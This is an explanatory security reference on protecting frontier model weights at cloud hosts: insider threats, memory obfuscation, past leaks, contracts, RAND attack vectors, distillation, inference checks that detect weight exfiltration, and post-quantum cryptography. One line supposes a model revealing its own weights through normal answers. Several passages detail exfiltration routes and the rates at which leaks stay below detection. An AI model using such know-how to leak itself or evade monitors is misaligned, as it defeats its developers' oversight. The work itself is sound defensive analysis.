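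Another participant in the discussion argued that staff at a well-run cloud company couldn't reach customers' data. Amazon's Nitro system, which relies partly on dedicated hardware, is supposed to give Amazon's staff no means of doing so, and the security company NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that attackers with physical access have often succeeded. He also thought that a paper by Anthropic on confidential computing implied that existing data centres fell short.

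Nitro is good evidence of protection against a single dishonest administrator, but weaker evidence of protection against a theft that senior executives support, because Amazon designs and updates Nitro itself. In Bedrock, Amazon also owns the account that holds the weights, so a promise to keep Amazon's staff out of customers' data may not cover that account.

Nothing Anthropic or its hosts have published settles the matter, but the following evidence would help:

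- The number of people at each host who have authorised access to the weights, and what that access allows them to do.
- An independent auditor's findings on how each host meets the standard.
- Whether confidential computing protects the servers, and who controls the key service.
- The results of a test in which hired attackers, with help from the host's management, try to extract a dummy model from a running server.

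The last would be the most informative because it directly tests Habryka's third step. Anthropic could show the details to an outside reviewer and publish only the conclusions.

### Anthropic's policy since 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. They explain that the old version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place.

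Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic will maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections. This version no longer lists the attackers those protections must withstand, and it drops the reference to corporate espionage teams and the footnote about insiders. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about risk. For models that could help people who have basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that theft of the weights won't make individuals and small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

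For more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 across the industry, but says it can't commit to this unilaterally. For one of these capabilities, automating research, it adds that companies bound by a credible safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google joined such a regime, Anthropic could leave it out of the threat model, even though Google hosts Claude and competes with Anthropic.

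The policy also provides for some outside scrutiny. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must describe its security measures. It must commission an external review if the report covers models above the threshold for automated research and redacts important information. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether its controls work. Habryka's accusation would be hard to make under the new text because Anthropic no longer makes the specific promise he relied on, but the new wording doesn't make the weights any safer at a host.

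### Weights in accelerator memory

Habryka's third step depends on what an attacker would find in a running server. When the server starts, it decrypts the files and sends the weights to its accelerators over PCIe, an internal connection. The weights then stay in the accelerators' memory until the server shuts down. The accelerators read the weights repeatedly while producing an answer but never change them.

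NVIDIA's confidential computing encrypts PCIe traffic and controls which programs may read the accelerator's memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the data in that memory remains unencrypted because decrypting it at every read would be too slow. The paper also says that most operators run models without confidential computing, which it estimates adds 10% to 20% to response times.

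With ordinary software, a raw copy of this memory is fairly easy to interpret. To run quickly, the software stores each table of weights in one unbroken block, usually with the tables in the order the model uses them. An attacker with the raw bytes can work out where each layer begins and rebuild the model.

CloakLM is a program that removes this pattern. It is meant for attackers who are near the server but don't control it, such as another customer on the same network or a technician who attaches a probe to the PCIe connection. It combines three methods:

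- It fills spare PCIe capacity with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone copying memory by that route.
- It loads the model's layers in random order, so that the traffic doesn't reveal the model's structure.
- It scatters the weights across the accelerator's memory in pages of 2 MB and can reshuffle them later.

The server keeps track of where each page is, so the model works as before. Jain and colleagues tested the program on language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and on a small classifier:

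| Measure | Ordinary server | With CloakLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of memory ranges in unbroken stretches (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | 91% | 2% |
| Largest piece rebuilt from a memory copy in about 8 hours | 11 GB | No more than 64 MB |
| Accuracy of the classifier rebuilt from PCIe traffic | About 0.9 | About 0.5, no better than chance |
| Time to copy 48 GB over PCIe | 45 seconds | More than 8 minutes |

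The added time was small. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for the smallest language model and 35.5 seconds longer for the largest, a little over a second per billion parameters. At that rate, Developer A's model would take about 20 minutes longer to load, or less if its accelerators can load in parallel. Reshuffling took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator and had a negligible effect on response times if the server did it only about once every 1,000 steps.

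The protection may be weaker than these results suggest. In the memory test, the attacker tried different orders of the pages until the model gave a known correct answer. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can go in

32! ≈ 2.6 × 10^35

different orders, so trial and error is hopeless. But each page still contains about a million readable weights. A cleverer attacker might find statistical similarities between neighbouring pages, much as people match colours in a jigsaw puzzle. Jain and colleagues didn't test such an attack. They also simulated the PCIe attack in software, without a physical probe, and used it only on the classifier.

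CloakLM gives Developer A little protection against Host B itself. Jain and colleagues assume that the server's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy. An administrator at Host B who controls any of these could locate the pages and put them back in order.

### Two leaks from 2023 and 2024

There appears to be no public report of a cloud host stealing frontier weights. The two leaks that RAND cited in 2024 seem to have come from people who had received the files for research or business.

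In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. Meta told The Verge that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its way of releasing the models. Meta didn't say in the statement who had leaked the files. The leaker may have been an approved researcher or somebody who deceived Meta to get them.

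In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face, and people noticed that its answers resembled those of a commercial model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the source was "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The leaked files were a compressed, watermarked version of an older model that Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had helped identify the employee. He suggested giving Mistral credit and didn't demand that the uploader remove the files.

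Mistral could have prevented the leak by running the model itself and giving the customer access to it without the weights. A better identity check wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the customer was genuine.

### What each remaining measure can do

After the transfer, Developer A still has several ways to influence what Host B does, but most of them work only after something has gone wrong.

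| Measure | Prevents misuse | Detects misuse | Helps punish misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract terms | Only by deterrence | No | Yes |
| Audit rights | Only by deterrence | Sometimes | Yes, as evidence |
| Short-lived keys | Only where the software obeys | No | No |
| Revocation | Only where the software obeys | No | Yes, by ending the service |
| A different mark for each recipient | Only by deterrence | If the copy turns up | Yes, as evidence |

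A small penalty weakens a contract's terms, and cloud contracts commonly cap the damages that either side can recover. If Developer A spent $500 million on training and the cap is $50 million, Host B would owe at most a tenth of the training cost. Developer A should negotiate an exception to the cap for misuse of the weights. It should also limit in writing which staff may handle the weights. US trade secret law protects only owners who took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and such terms would help Developer A show that it did.

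An audit depends heavily on records that Host B controls. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras or tamper-proof access logs for the machines running Claude, and noted that a host could lie about where those machines were. Auditors can make lying harder by arriving unannounced and choosing which servers to inspect.

Outsiders may be the first to notice a problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks when an outside tip alerted Anthropic in April 2026, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors got access only to the models, and nobody took any weights.

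Refusing to renew a short-lived key, or revoking one early, helps in a dispute with an otherwise honest host, but not against someone who has already copied the weights. Host B will probably ask for notice, perhaps 30 days, before Developer A may cut it off, because Host B's own customers depend on the model. Developer A should agree only with an exception for suspected theft.

A watermark can identify the data centre that a leaked copy came from, but not the person who leaked it. Two dishonest recipients could compare their copies to find and blur the differences. Host B could also argue that the leak came from Developer A, which created the marked copy. Developer A's case would be stronger if it deleted that copy after delivery and kept proof of the deletion.

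### When the recipient changes owner

If a competitor of Developer A bought all the shares in Host B, it could appoint the executives who run the data centre. No files would move, the company that signed the contract would still exist, and its servers would still pass attestation. The logs of Developer A's gateway and key service would look the same as before the purchase.

Developer A needs a contract term that covers changes of control. A term that only forbids Host B from assigning the contract may not be enough, because in a share sale the contract usually stays with the same company. The term should also cover a sale of Host B's parent company, or of just the data centre that holds the weights. It should require notice before the sale is complete and let Developer A end the agreement. Developer A can then set the keys to expire by the completion date and renew them only if its lawyers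 clear the new owner.

A company that only manages keys can change owners too. If Developer A had chosen OPAQUE to run its key-release service, Anthropic's purchase of OPAQUE in October 2026 would have put a competitor in charge of that service.

If Host B becomes insolvent, a court-appointed official who has a duty to raise money for its creditors may take control. Lenders may seize the servers and sell them. Someone has to shut the servers down and wipe their keys before the servers leave the building, but Host B may have dismissed the staff who know how.

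Developer A can't rely on a term that ends the contract when Host B becomes insolvent. US bankruptcy law makes many such terms unenforceable, although there are exceptions, including for some licences that the holder can't transfer without the owner's consent. The law also automatically bars many actions against a bankrupt company without the court's permission, possibly including revoking a key. An expiry date that both companies agreed on long before the insolvency is probably safer, but Developer A's lawyers should check in advance whether the company could lawfully refuse to renew the key.

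## Thefts that need no authorised transfer

An intruder who copies weights from a server already running the model doesn't have to submit a transfer order, so Developer A's approvers and key service have nothing to refuse. Some attackers can do without the weights by training an imitation on the model's answers or stealing Developer A's training methods.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

In its 2024 report, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. It included an attack if it found evidence of a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

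The next table uses RAND's categories, but the ratings are this reference's own. The ratings apply if Developer A uses signed orders, multi-party approval and attested key release, and all three work as intended. "Hinders" means these controls stop some of the attacks in the category.

| Category | Attacks | Effect of transfer authentication | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Hinders | Altered software can't get the key, but approved software may have a flaw that an attacker can exploit after it starts |
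| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Hinders | One stolen login can't authorise a transfer, but it may open a machine that holds decrypted weights |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Hinders | One stolen signing key isn't enough, but a flaw in the key service can make every signature irrelevant |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Doesn't touch | The attacker uses a copy or a route that the checks don't cover |
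| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Doesn't touch | The attacker works through the model's answers or the software that runs it |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Hinders | A wiretap on the transfer yields encrypted files, but signals leaking from a running machine may reveal more |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Hinders | A stolen drive is unreadable, but a running server has the weights in memory |
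| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Hinders | Attestation detects software that changed after approval, but not a weakness that was there before |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Hinders | One bribed approver can't release the key, but a bribed engineer may already work with the weights |

No category gets the rating "blocks", because each one includes at least one attack that needs no new transfer.

A forgotten copy is probably the simplest case. Suppose a researcher at Developer A put a decrypted checkpoint on a test server to investigate a bug and never deleted it. Anyone who breaks into that server can take the weights without contacting the key service, and the transfer log shows nothing unusual. Better approval procedures wouldn't prevent this. Developer A would have to search its own machines for stray copies and stop people from making new ones. Among RAND's (2024) top recommendations to developers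 was to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access. RAND judged that developers could do this within a year, but that few had.

A spy on the staff is harder to deal with. RAND's list includes "candidate placement", in which an attacker gets someone hired, and "organizationally approved access". A state could help a capable engineer get a job at Developer A, where she does good work for two years and receives permission to handle weights because her job requires it. Unlike the Bybit thieves, she doesn't have to deceive any approvers. RAND's experts disagreed about many things but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

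Attackers can also exploit a flaw in the software that runs the model. RAND estimated that an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting one, while the most capable state would have a more than 80% chance. These figures are easy to misread. They are rough averages of expert opinion about a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. They don't mean that a state has an 80% chance of stealing a frontier model. On the other hand, many attackers may try. If 20 amateurs each had an independent 10% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is

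1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

Cheap equipment helps weaker attackers too. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. But eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible only for state-level attackers, whose abilities RAND's experts disagreed about most. RAND thinks its assessment may be too optimistic, partly because the public never learns of most advanced operations. It also assumed that any state attacker is foreign. A developer whose own government is willing to act against it at home would find its weights much harder to protect.

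### How well developers are protected now

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five levels, citing security assessments. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters couldn't verify it. Press accounts of the article don't identify who made the assessments or what they examined, so their weight is hard to judge. Newmoney's *Financial Times* points out that the rating concerns how well the companies could resist an attack, not whether anyone has stolen a model.

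Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's security practices. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what protection against China requires.

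Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in securing its weights. According to Newsit, the company accepts that it needs to invest more in defending against advanced state attackers, and considers protecting the most powerful models a national security matter that requires companies and governments to cooperate. OpenAI said that securing its models is one of its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI. In the replies as reported, neither company disputes the rating.

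Anthropic's statements from before the article appeared may be better evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. The company also maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of security, though it does have a reason to say that its competitors share its weaknesses.

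All of this fits Thiergart's guess in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If both estimates are right, the two companies have made some progress in a year and a half but remain well short of SL4. A careful transfer procedure is still worth having at their current level, because it can stop criminals and dishonest employees. A state that wanted the weights would probably look for a weaker point than the transfer.

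Data centres may be one such point. TIME's *Exclusive Report* covers a 2025 study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. They visited a data centre with former special forces members and concluded that all of the top AI data centres at the time were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. People they interviewed said that attackers had once stolen intellectual property from a large US company's AI data centre. TIME doesn't report what the attackers took, and the account is second-hand, so it isn't evidence that anyone has stolen frontier weights. The Harris brothers also warned that companies might be unable to retrofit some sites with adequate security. If so, Developer A could have trouble fixing Host B's building after signing the contract.

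Rosen says that reaching a higher level could also slow the development of new models, because companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and restrict what employees can see. She wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser whom RAND consulted for its 2024 report, told the Financial Times that the companies should "be required to do a lot more". A requirement that applied to all of them would at least reduce the competitive disadvantage of being the first to slow down.

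### Distillation

Distillation means training a new model (the student) on the answers of an existing one (the teacher), without moving the teacher's weights. A company could collect answers from Developer A's model through an ordinary customer account by asking questions that require the skills it wants to copy. It could have another model write the questions.

Training reduces the student's loss, which here measures how badly its predictions fit the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss is the average of −ln(student's probability), weighted by the teacher's probabilities:

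−(0.7 × ln 0.4 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 + 0.1 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.99.

If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would be about 0.80, the lowest possible value. Training adjusts the student's weights in small steps to lower the loss. Many services show customers only the chosen word, not the probabilities. The student can still learn from the words alone, but it needs more of them.

Distillation uses very little data compared with theft. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at about 4 bytes per token, come to

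10^6 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 4 × 10^9 bytes = 4 GB,

which is 0.2% of Developer A's checkpoint. A million ordinary users receive several times as much text in a day, so an egress limit that leaves room for them also leaves room for the distiller. Nor would authentication help, since the account and the requests may be perfectly valid. The distiller is breaking Developer A's terms of service, if they forbid this, but isn't taking anything that other customers can't have.

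A student learns mainly what the distiller's questions cover, so if none of them are about Norwegian tax law, the student may learn little about it. The distiller also needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough computing power to train it. A thief with the weights immediately gets everything the model can do. RAND includes distillation among its AI-specific attacks, and most of its experts agreed that nobody could say with much confidence how feasible these attacks were.

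Developer A can make distillation more expensive by checking who its customers are, limiting each customer's use of the model, and looking for groups of accounts that ask unusually systematic questions. When a host serves the model, the host may have to do this work. Amazon Bedrock, for example, keeps customers' prompts private from the developer. Developer A's contract should therefore require Host B to look for distillation and report it, because Developer A may otherwise have no way to find out.

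### Checking a model's answers for hidden weights

An attacker who controls the server that runs a model could try to smuggle the weights out in small pieces, hidden in answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit this. One of the paper's five authors works at Anthropic.

The proposal relies on a language model's output being largely reproducible. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses a random-looking number to pick one. A starting value called the seed determines all of these numbers, so someone with the same model, request and seed should get almost exactly the same answer.

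A separate, trusted server can use the seed to check the first server's answer. Suppose the model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the seed produces the number 0.62. The running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and the software picks the first token whose total is above 0.62, which is the second. If the answer contains the third token instead, the trusted server has reason to suspect a problem.

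A mismatch isn't always suspicious, because chips round numbers slightly differently. If the seed had produced 0.5000, a machine that calculated the first token's probability as 0.5001 would pick that token, and one that calculated it as 0.4999 would pick the second, even if nobody had tampered with either machine. The trusted server therefore estimates how likely a machine nobody had tampered with would have been to choose each token. It has to allow some variation, which an attacker could use to hide a little information. Rinberg and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how much information an attacker could send out this way without raising an alarm.

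This takes less processor time than generating the answer twice, because the trusted server already has the finished text and can process it all at once instead of token by token, which is typically 3 to 10 times as fast. Cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly would require less trust, but for some models they take hundreds or thousands of seconds per token.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an attacker who wanted to avoid detection would be limited to less than 0.5% of the capacity otherwise available, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of one. The paper reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as 10^-2 (1%) in one place and 10^-2 percent (0.01%) in another. For a service with millions of customers, an alarm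 might be useful at the lower rate but go off so often at the higher one that staff learn to ignore it.

The next table applies the 200-fold slowdown to Developer A's checkpoint, assuming the model outputs 30 GB of text a day and the thief uses all of it. The two smaller sizes are the compressed versions from the discussion of egress limits. Nobody appears to have tested the method on a model with a trillion parameters, or shown that a copy at 0.1 bits per parameter would be any good.

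| Bits per parameter | Size | Time without checks | Time with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2 TB | 67 days | 37 years |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 4.8 days | 2.6 years |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 10 hours | 83 days |

Even 2.6 years is probably long enough for newer models to overtake the stolen one. Rinberg and colleagues similarly argue that a leak that takes months or years may be of little use to the thief. They also consider very fast leaks, such as 10,000 compromised servers that each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights. A leak this fast has to exceed the undetectable rate, and the developer then needs to respond automatically because people would be too slow.

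The main assumption is that the attacker doesn't also control the trusted server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating it and giving it different hardware and software from the servers that answer customers, which is practical because the trusted server can be slower. But it needs the weights, so Developer A would have another copy to protect. If Host B ran both servers, a dishonest Host B could also make their results match.

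The method covers only one route by which weights can leave. It can't detect someone who copies them over another network connection or carries off a drive. It also can't catch a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, since the trusted server would get the same answer. Distillation goes undetected for the same reason, because every answer the distiller collects is one the model really gave. The checks can also detect faulty chips and software bugs, which cause a server to give answers that the trusted server can't reproduce. This may make the checks easier for a company to justify financially.

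### Theft of training methods

A developer's knowledge of how to train a model can be worth stealing even if nobody can reach the weights. This knowledge includes the architecture, the choice and preparation of data, and the small discoveries that make training cheaper or improve the model.

RAND focused on weights in its 2024 report partly because it considered them easier to protect than a model's architecture. An architecture contains much less information, so an engineer can memorise it and leave with it. More people also need to know it, including the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run faster. Many people use the weights, but hardly anyone needs to read all of them.

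Under an egress limit of 100 kB per second, the uncompressed checkpoint would take 231 days to transfer, but a 50 kB description of a training method would take half a second. Encryption and attestation also do little to protect a method, because staff have to understand it to use it. An employee who moves to a competitor may pass some of it on without copying any files, and perhaps without meaning to.

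A stolen method is less immediately useful than stolen weights because the thief still has to pay for the chips and data to train a model. This limits the likely thieves to companies and states that can afford it. But a method may stay valuable for longer. Developer A's checkpoint will be out of date when its successor appears, whereas a more efficient way of training could help a competitor with several later models.

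Developer A's best options are organisational. It can divide a project so that few people know all of it, keep sensitive results out of documents that the whole company can read, and screen the staff who do see them. These measures slow research by making it harder for researchers to discuss each other's results. Developer A should also send only what Host B needs to run the model. That includes the weights, the architecture and the serving software, but not the training code or the notes on failed experiments. If the transfer order lists exactly 400 files, nobody can add a folder of research notes to the delivery unnoticed.

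### The NSA's warning about encryption

Signed orders and encrypted files depend on mathematical problems that attackers can't solve. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency said that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. It urged the operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

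The NSA called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. But in a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity bodies the same day, it said recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove several methods that the government hasn't approved, including some that websites and software publishers commonly use. The guidance didn't say that anyone had broken or weakened those methods. Free Press Journal went further than the agencies did, reporting that officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had software capable of breaking certain encryption standards.

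The discoveries are still secret. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published theoretical work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the government's post-quantum standards. Its new method would need a quantum computer and beats existing attacks only for keys much larger than anyone uses. A US official said that the NSA's warning concerned something else, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes the secret findings to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the official declined to name the companies. Developer A doesn't know which cryptographic methods are affected, so it can only look at where it would be most exposed.

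The encrypted checkpoint files are probably safe from quantum computers. UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition* lists AES-256, a standard method for encrypting large files with a single secret key, as still part of the NSA's recommended suite. The key itself is more vulnerable, because Developer A sends it to Host B encrypted with Host B's public key, and quantum computers threaten public-key methods such as RSA.

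In the earlier example with small numbers, Host B published the pair (55, 7) and Developer A sent the number 2. An eavesdropper who recorded the 2 couldn't use it then, but if he later learns to factor 55 into 5 × 11, he can work out Host B's private key, 3, and calculate 2^3 = 8, the key to the checkpoint. Host B can't prevent this by deleting its private key after the transfer, because the attacker can work it out from the published pair.

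The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. The danger to Developer A depends on how long its checkpoint matters. A model decrypted when it is ten years old may have no commercial value, but it could still be dangerous if it contains knowledge that hasn't otherwise spread, such as information about biological weapons. Sending the encrypted files by courier and only the key over a network would help, because an eavesdropper on the network could then get the key but not the files.

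Developer A can protect new transfers by using a post-quantum method for the key. The NSA's suite specifies ML-KEM-1024, which is based on lattices. Anthropic said that its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". A cautious developer might therefore combine ML-KEM with a conventional method, so that an attacker has to break both. For systems that can't yet change, Matishak and Martin report that the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods as a stopgap, such as 3,072-bit RSA.

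An attacker who broke a signature method in 2035 by working out private keys from public ones could sign a new transfer order himself. He couldn't use an order that expired in 2026, because the key service refuses expired orders. Multi-party approval wouldn't stop him if all three approvers used the same method, since he could forge all three signatures the same way. Developer A could require one of the signatures to use a different method, and should have its key service reject the old method once the new one is in place. Old receipts and deletion statements would also be weaker evidence unless someone signed them again before the original method failed.

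Attestation may be the slowest part to fix. A server's evidence depends on signing keys and certificates that come with the chip, and Developer A can't replace them with its own software update. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA gives priority to firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in components that a machine's other security checks depend on. These may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Host B may run the servers it buys this year for a long time, so Developer A should ask which signature methods they support before agreeing to send them a checkpoint.
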